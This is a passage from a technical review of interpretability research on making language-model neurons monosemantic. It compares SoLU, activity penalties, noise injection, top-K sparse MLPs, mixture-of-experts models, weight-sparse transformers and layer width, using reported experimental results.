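Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made an early attempt to design a language model with more readable neurons. They replaced the usual GELU activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax gives neuron i the share e^(xᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(xⱼ), so a neuron with a large input reduces the output of all the others. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

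This competition penalises features that are spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, so a rotation could turn one into the other. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 1.

SoLU alone made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the mean from the layer's outputs and divides the result by their standard deviation. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones of the same size.

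Some of the authors spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35 per cent without it. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the shares were 42 and 33 per cent. They examined only 60 neurons from each model, so a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the SoLU and ordinary models of that size, which suggests that competition explains only part of the gain.

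LayerNorm also created a way around the competition. The softmax divides every neuron's output by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any common factor, so

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × eˣ).

SoLU shrinks the activations of a feature that is spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm can enlarge them again before they reach the next layer. One author checked this by sorting about a thousand responses of a neuron for the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated responses were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The check was informal, covered only one neuron, and was not blinded. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their readability measure because it covers only strong activations.

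They took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that the network needed superposition. That is plausible, but they had originally added LayerNorm to improve training, and better training could also explain the recovery. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive to compress information. They treat this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse.

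### Penalising activity

A more direct approach is to penalise activity in the training loss. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated language models with a ReLU in the gate and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the neurons' average absolute output. More than 99 per cent of activations became zero, with a negligible effect on performance. Special software that skipped the zeros made the models run up to 20.5 per cent faster and train up to 21.9 per cent faster. The paper lists benefits in speed, energy and memory, so it doesn't show whether the neurons became more readable. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) likewise reports speed and loss. It set 90 per cent of activations to zero by changing the activation function partway through training and adding a sparsity penalty.

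Sparse activity doesn't imply monosemantic neurons, because a neuron can fire rarely and still respond to several features. An L1 penalty also doesn't prevent neurons from mixing features by accident, as Lecomte and colleagues found in their networks.

Networks can also evade the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging the output weights to compensate, which was the gap in the original version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem. Suppose a neuron with activity a and output weight w has to contribute aw = 1 to the next layer, and the loss includes λa + μw². The lowest possible cost is then about

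1.9 × λ^(2/3) × μ^(1/3),

which falls to zero as the weight cost μ does. An activity cost therefore needs a weight cost to support it. Bricken and colleagues found a practical example, reported in *Emergence of sparse representations from noise*. Without a constraint on the size of the weights, an image network trained with an L1 penalty still became sparse, but it didn't learn filters like those in the visual cortex.

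Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, penalised activity in units designed to act like logical operations. Each unit in a feed-forward layer receives two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). One penalty pushes these values towards 0, while another, proportional to v(1 − v), pushes each value v towards either 0 or 1. The second penalty caused a problem that the following identity explains, where m is the average of v:

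average of v(1 − v) = m(1 − m) − variance of v.

The penalty is zero both for a value that is always 1 and for one that switches cleanly between 0 and 1, so training turned useful detectors into constants. Oskin fixed this by requiring each value to have a minimum variance. This also makes it harder to evade the activity penalty, because shrinking a value reduces its variance.

The final model performed about as well as an ordinary one, and Oskin classed 78 per cent of the values in its feed-forward layers as legible. A legible value switches clearly between 0 and 1 and depends on the context, but it may not represent a single concept, and Oskin acknowledges that such a unit can still respond to an incoherent set of tokens. Only about half the units had outputs that corresponded to a recognisable category of words, and the model spread abstract concepts over many units.

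### Adding noise

Noise can make activity sparse without an explicit penalty. Bricken and colleagues added noise to images and trained ReLU networks to reconstruct the clean versions. Noise can push the input of a neuron that should be silent above the threshold of zero, causing a false response. When the noise in a neuron's input has standard deviation s, the average false response is 0.40s if the clean input is exactly at the threshold, but only 0.008s if it is 2s below. Training therefore favors neurons whose input is well below the threshold most of the time and rises well above it when they are needed.

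Larger incoming weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. The same noise also disturbs any active neurons with similar incoming weights, and their errors add up, which encourages neurons to specialise. As Bricken and colleagues increased the noise, fewer neurons were active, and many learned filters resembling those of the retina and visual cortex.

They also trained small GPT-2 models with three MLP layers, adding noise before each layer. At one noise level, the share of active neurons fell from 17 to 6 per cent in the first layer, from 18 to 2 per cent in the second and from 30 to 13 per cent in the third. The layers stayed sparse after the noise was removed, and only the highest noise level significantly harmed performance. Noise harmed AlexNet, an image classifier, much more. Its accuracy on new images was about 62 per cent after noisy training, compared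 with 82 per cent without noise, even though they had removed the noise well before training ended.

Networks can also evade noise. When Bricken and colleagues injected noise between layers of another network, the preceding layers produced very large activations that drowned it out. To evade an L1 penalty, a network does the reverse and makes its activations small.

These results are compatible with Marshall and Kirchner's argument that networks need redundancy to cope with noise, because the noise enters at a different point. Dropout deletes the outputs of neurons, so a network can protect information by repeating it across several of them. Noise in a layer's input gets through only when neurons are active, so the layer can block it by keeping most of them silent.

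Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training could reduce polysemanticity, but their language-model experiments measured sparsity and performance, not how easy the neurons were to interpret. They also suggest that brains may use sparse codes mainly to cope with noise, with lower energy use as an added benefit. If so, sparse activity in the brain is weaker evidence for the importance of energy than it appears.

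### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set a fixed limit on the number of active neurons. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where TopK keeps the K largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Normalisation can enlarge the small activations that SoLU leaves behind, but it can't bring back an activation that is exactly zero.

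They trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model had five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The width of the MLP layers ranged from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers gave neurons that were almost never active new random weights. The final loss approximately followed

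loss = 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same.

The researchers chose a model with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8 for closer study. A dense model, with no limit on activity, reached the same loss with 1,024 neurons per layer. The sparse model's MLP layers take about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's, because it has to calculate the inputs to all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest outputs.

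To measure readability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to decide which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The researchers tested 100 neurons from each model:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
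| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Extra width helped a little, and limiting activity helped much more. Some of the improvement may come from deleting weak responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons in ordinary language models with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. The two were about equally monosemantic on strong activations alone, but the neurons did noticeably worse when weaker ones were included. Deleting weak responses is still an improvement if the model can do without them, as the sparse model can.

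Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a recognisable theme in each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story, which supports the scores. In their examples, a neuron that detects "good" and "great" responds weakly to words including "fun" and "sure", which are at least related.

They also looked for small groups of neurons that could reproduce a prediction on their own. After a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something, 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95 per cent of its original probability. They found groups of at most 50 neurons that met this standard for 15 of 16 prompts, with a median size of 12. For some prompts, however, removing the group left most of the probability, so other neurons must have been able to produce the same prediction. The paper doesn't give group sizes in a dense model for comparison.

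The theory helps explain why both the width and the activity limit matter. If two features never occur together, only one neuron is active at a time whether or not they share it, so the limit doesn't discourage sharing. Having plenty of neurons makes sharing unnecessary, but it doesn't stop a network from spreading each feature over many of them. Limiting the network to eight active neurons does. A narrow model with the same limit should therefore still have many polysemantic neurons. The paper doesn't report a readability score for such a model, but the researchers have released all 35 models, so others could test this.

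A strict limit may also encourage neurons that represent combinations of features. If two features often occur together, one neuron for the pair uses one of the eight places instead of two. Several of the 20 neurons seem to work this way. One responds to "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing", and another to "listen" in "did not listen". Like the earlier "red square" neuron, they are monosemantic if the combination counts as one feature.

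Because the sparse model's neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues also used them to test dictionary learning methods. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions each found with the neurons' true output vectors. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder, while random directions would score about 0.24. The autoencoder did poorly even though k log(d/k) is about 55 for 8 active neurons out of 8,192, well below the 256 dimensions available. This supports the earlier point that sparse autoencoders can miss features that are recoverable in principle.

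### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

Korznikov and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse model's middle layer. The dense layer had no limit on activity and did not have to predict text. It imitated the sparse layer fairly accurately, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the dense layer's average activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of a typical dense neuron's activity. The four sparse neurons with the most influence on one dense neuron responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each predicted a different kind of continuation. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with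 0.15 after shuffling.

The toy models would predict polysemantic neurons here. Each sparse neuron is active on about one token in a thousand on average, and there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones. The experiment shows polysemanticity with features that a network learned from text rather than ones researchers invented.

The figure of 150 needs some caution, however, because it follows almost automatically from the figure of 20 (8,192 × 20/1,024 = 160). Also, up to eight sparse neurons are active at once, so the activity attributed to one includes responses to the others. This probably makes the dense neurons look more mixed than they are. It also weakens the finding that sparse neurons that are often active together share more of their dense neurons. If two sparse neurons were always active together, this method would give them identical results even if the dense layer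 represented them separately.

The experiment also doesn't separate two possible causes of mixing, because the dense layer had both fewer neurons and no activity limit. The dense language model with 8,192 neurons per layer was much less readable than the sparse one, so removing the limit may cause some mixing by itself. Training a dense layer with 8,192 neurons on the same task would show how much of the mixing came from having fewer neurons.

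### Activity limits in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models limit activity in blocks of neurons, called experts, and Elhage and colleagues predicted that they would have less superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, support this prediction with their finding that models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time are more monosemantic. They did not find the sudden changes that dense toy models show as features become rarer or more important.

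*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could detect a concept from the activity of a few neurons in language models. In mixture-of-experts models, the classifier often did nearly as well with one neuron as with several. It did worse on dense models, especially when it could use only one neuron. This suggests that more concepts have their own neuron in mixture-of-experts models but, like the separability score in the last section, it doesn't show that each of those neurons responds only to that concept.

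Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect particular pairs of words. For each pair, they checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best candidate neuron contained the pair. It did for 20.1 per cent of pairs in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and for almost none in dense models. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models can represent such specific features because they have many more neurons.

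Other evidence is less favourable. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which the active units of mixture-of-experts models remained polysemantic, and Cammarata found that the neurons in such models looked much like those in dense models. In the models that inneratom-ai studied, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens. Routing also does not limit or penalise activity within a chosen expert. If mixture-of-experts models have more monosemantic neurons, the most likely reason is that they have more neurons to represent their features.

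### Were the theorems' conditions met?

The energy theorems predict one feature per neuron when outputs are nonnegative, the objective penalizes both activity and weights, and neurons outnumber features. Few of these experiments come close to meeting all the conditions. In the table, "none added" means the researchers didn't add a weight penalty to their usual training recipe.

| Change | Nonnegative outputs | Activity cost | Weight cost | Evidence on monosemantic neurons |
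|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Nearly, before LayerNorm | Competition only | None added | Strong responses became more readable in most models |
| L1 penalty on gated neurons | No, only the gate | Yes | None added | Not reported |
| Oskin's logical units | Yes | Yes | Minimum variance instead | Clear on-off responses, some with mixed meanings |
| Noise | Yes, with ReLU | Indirect | None added | Specialised image filters, no test on text |
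| Sparse Transformer | Yes | Fixed limit | Weight decay | Much more readable |
| Mixture of experts | No, if gated | Limit on blocks | None added | Conflicting |

Oskin's units satisfy most of the theorems' conditions, yet some still respond to unrelated tokens. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Oskin's layers have no more parameters than ordinary ones and probably fewer units than features. The Sparse Transformer has 32 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, compared with four in a typical small model, and its data are much simpler than ordinary text.

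The best test of the theory here compares the Sparse Transformer with the dense model of the same width. Both have ReLU neurons and the same training recipe, including weight decay, so the main difference is the limit on activity. The dense model's neurons were much harder to describe. Similarly, when Whittington and colleagues removed the penalty on activity, their network's neurons mixed features. But the theorems assume a penalty on squared activity, not a limit on the number of active neurons. They also don't cover inputs that are already in superposition, as the inputs to these layers probably are. The comparison is therefore good evidence that limiting activity favours monosemantic neurons when there are plenty of neurons, but it doesn't confirm the theorems.

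## Do sparser connections or wider layers make neurons monosemantic?

Both can help. Wider layers remove the need for features to share neurons, and sparse connections make it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. The clearest results come from small models, and the main method of training with sparse connections needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Why wiring costs favour modules

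Penalizing connections tends to produce modules, groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. In a brain, the penalty includes the space and energy that wiring takes up. Clune, Mouret and Lipson showed this effect in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) by evolving small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to combine a judgement about each side. Networks selected for performance alone tended to mix the processing of the two sides. When selection also favoured fewer connections, the networks became more modular.

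Counting connections shows why. Suppose four neurons process the eight pixels. If two neurons handle each side, each connects to four pixels, for a total of 4 × 4 = 16 connections. If all four neurons handle both sides, each connects to all eight pixels, for a total of 4 × 8 = 32.

Modules can still contain polysemantic neurons. If every neuron in the left-hand module needs all four left-hand pixels, and every later neuron needs the output of the whole module, then mixing features within the module adds no connections. Separate wiring also doesn't guarantee separate functions. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments on toy networks with built-in modules, in which the modules specialised only when they were almost completely separate.

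### A language model with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited wiring far more strictly than evolution does. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero in most places in the network, which mildly limited activity too.

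To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit. A circuit is a set of nodes that can do the task while every other node is fixed at its average value, and its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting its nodes. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream.

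Gao and colleagues found that, at the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the output of the second to the end of the string. Only some of the nodes were also monosemantic on ordinary code.

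Sparser models of a given size had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. The wider model has more ways to place its connections and fewer connections per neuron.

Some neurons stayed polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous, or that their layers were still too narrow. The layers had thousands of neurons, whereas large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

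### Are the small circuits real?

Comparing models by their number of connections favors sparse models even if their computation is no simpler. Ten nodes that take input from ten others can have 100 connections in a dense model, but only about ten if one weight in ten is nonzero.

Zhang found this effect in an image model, DeiT-III, after removing weights from the trained model and retraining it to recover accuracy. With 70 and 90 per cent of the weights removed, the circuits for recognising a class had about a third and a ninth as many weights. But the share of nodes in these circuits rose slightly, by between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points from the dense model's 15 per cent. The connections also became more modular. A measure of how much more cleanly they split into groups than shuffled connections do rose from 0.27 to 0.54 and then to 1.03. However, the neurons in the last block were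 no better at singling out a class than those in the original model.

Removing weights after training is a weaker intervention than training with few weights, because the network has already learned its features. Zhang also kept 10 to 30 per cent of the weights, many times the share in the sparsest language models. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that sparse training simplifies circuits, but it does show that sparse or modular weights aren't evidence of simpler circuits.

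In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the language-model experiment on simple stories, but measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of connections. Circuits in the sparse models were smaller on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

The search for circuits was unreliable, though. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that would follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", which the model had no reason to do. The search found one with about 30 nodes that did this more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for the real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. In another test, on a kind of sentence the search hadn't used, the original model chose the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time, but many of the extracted circuits almost always chose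 the wrong one.

Such circuits can work because the search removed nodes whose effects happen to cancel, or because normalisation amplifies the few activations that remain. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger. The search also set removed nodes to zero, whereas the original study used averages. Using zeros usually gave much smaller circuits, but perhaps less faithful ones. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Dense models have this problem too. Barez and colleagues note that circuits found by this kind of optimisation can depend on random choices and on settings such as the learning rate.

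A better test of a circuit is whether it predicts something new about the whole model. In the model trained on code, one circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. This is good evidence for their explanation of that circuit, though they had chosen it partly because it looked simple.

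### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed in ordinary text, rather than testing it on chosen tasks. A language model then wrote a rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. The first restoration had to recover at least 75% of the total loss caused by removing the weight, and the second at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on ten new samples.

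| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. A single weight usually matters less in a dense model, which makes its effect harder to describe. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. However, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight whose effect depends on the meaning of a sentence would fail the test.

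Readable weights also show how hard it is to count a neuron's features. One neuron in the model trained on code responded to numbers and had nine nonzero input weights. The rules for several of these weights picked out numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. The neuron is monosemantic if "number" counts as one feature, but its inputs represent finer features that it combines.

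### Equal loss, different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) tested width in an earlier and better controlled experiment. Small networks received 512 artificial features, about eight of them present at a time, compressed into 64 dimensions by a random projection. The input was therefore in superposition, much as the residual stream of a language model probably is. The networks had to recover the original features using a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them, or two per feature.

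The researchers presented each feature alone, added up a neuron's responses, and measured what share of the total came from the feature that it responded to most strongly. They called a neuron monosemantic if that share was above 99.9 per cent.

Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features each had a single monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Monosemantic neurons did not increase the loss here, and whether they formed depended on which solution training reached.

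Most of the monosemantic neurons had a negative bias, which acts as a threshold against interference. If all directions have length one, eight active features of random strength between 0 and 1 produce interference with a standard deviation of roughly

√(8 × 1/3 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.2.

In the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons did not respond to a feature until its strength reached about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, this threshold fell to about 0.3.

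Jermyn and colleagues then started training with every bias near −1. No neuron could respond at first, so they let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until the neurons began to respond and learn. This produced mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate they tried, with the same or slightly lower loss. A penalty on absolute activity produced about as many monosemantic neurons if they chose its strength well.

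About 65 neurons, close to the number of input dimensions, stayed highly polysemantic. Together they added a small amount to each output in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. A linear map of this kind can use any mixture of the features, so it did not require these neurons to separate them.

The effect of the starting biases depended on how many neurons there were:

| Neurons for 512 features | Loss of the more monosemantic networks, compared with ordinary starting biases |
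|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no noticeable difference |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | slightly lower |

These results fit the capacity theory fairly well, since monosemantic neurons are the better solution once the network has enough neurons. Adding neurons beyond 512 hardly reduced the loss but kept increasing the number of monosemantic neurons. Some features gained a second neuron, which let the network estimate their strength more accurately. Width didn't help when features were common. Once the number of features present at a time was about twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

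The method was less reliable on the harder task of computing absolute values. For this task, the networks needed a high learning rate or biases that shrank more slowly, because otherwise the thresholds disappeared before the networks learned to use them.

### Wider layers in language models

Wider layers have helped less in language models so far. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, making the layers of a dense model 32 times wider improved the accuracy of neuron descriptions only a little, probably by 0.03 to 0.18 given the uncertainty in the scores. Very wide layers can also leave neurons unused. With at most eight neurons active at a time, 3.5 per cent of neurons were never or almost never active in the model with 8,192 neurons per layer, compared with 22.9 per cent in the model with 16,384.

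One likely reason for the small gain is that a language model, unlike a toy model, has no fixed list of features. A wider layer can use its extra neurons to learn finer distinctions, as Cammarata's larger image models did, instead of separating the features it already has. Another reason is that training may produce mixed neurons even when they aren't necessary, as it did in the toy networks at low learning rates.

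Larger language models provide only indirect evidence, because developers usually increase width together with depth and training data. A good test would widen only the MLP layers of a large model and compare the neurons' responses.

### What each change makes expensive

An example shows how the two changes work together. Suppose that detecting a feature takes three input connections and that two later neurons use the result. The network has two such features, with different inputs and different users:

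| Code | Neurons | Connections | Can a later neuron read one feature without the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each feature | 2 | 10 | yes |
| Both features on one neuron | 1 | 10 | only with help from context |
| Both features spread over two neurons | 2 | 20 | yes, by combining the two outputs |

A shortage of neurons favours putting both features on one neuron. Extra width removes this reason for mixing features but doesn't discourage spreading each feature across neurons. Sparse connections discourage spreading, which takes twice as many connections in this example, but not sharing, because putting both features on one neuron takes no more connections than giving each its own.

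Sparse wiring should therefore work best in a wide layer, and Gao and colleagues found this when they widened their models without adding nonzero weights. Connections are then scarce, while adding a neuron takes few extra resources. The limit has to be on the number of connections because weight decay, as explained earlier, doesn't by itself discourage spreading.

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes another advantage of sparse weights. They ensure that neurons have few interactions and exclude the accidental connections that interference produces in ordinary models. Limiting neuron activity leaves those connections in place, even if few of them matter on any one input.

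The pattern of connections matters as well as their number. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computing that wide layers need by fixing a random set of connections before training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computing. The weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, learned which connections to keep during training.

### What would it cost at scale?

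Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the circuits built for dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. The dense circuits can't process scattered nonzero weights efficiently. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help somewhat, but they think even specialised chips couldn't close the gap, and they don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

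Scale may also make the circuits less readable. Attempts to scale the sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights have not kept the circuits readable. Training for longer made the models better at predicting code but generally made the circuits larger.

A less compute-intensive use of sparse models would be to explain dense ones. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. Part of the training loss came from runs in which one model computed the early layers and the other computed the rest. They then changed a coordinate in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was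 weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. For large models, the researchers suggest building a sparse counterpart only for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception.

Such resource-intensive training has to compete with less demanding ways of getting readable circuits, such as tracing neuron circuits in ordinary models, as Arora and colleagues did. Oskin changed the wiring of circuits indirectly, by penalising units that were active at the same time. Researchers could then edit a single unit for a concept that had previously involved 562, and the model predicted text as well as before. But the penalty also discouraged units from sharing building blocks, which may make it harder for the model to handle unfamiliar combinations of concepts. Oskin has not yet measured that effect.
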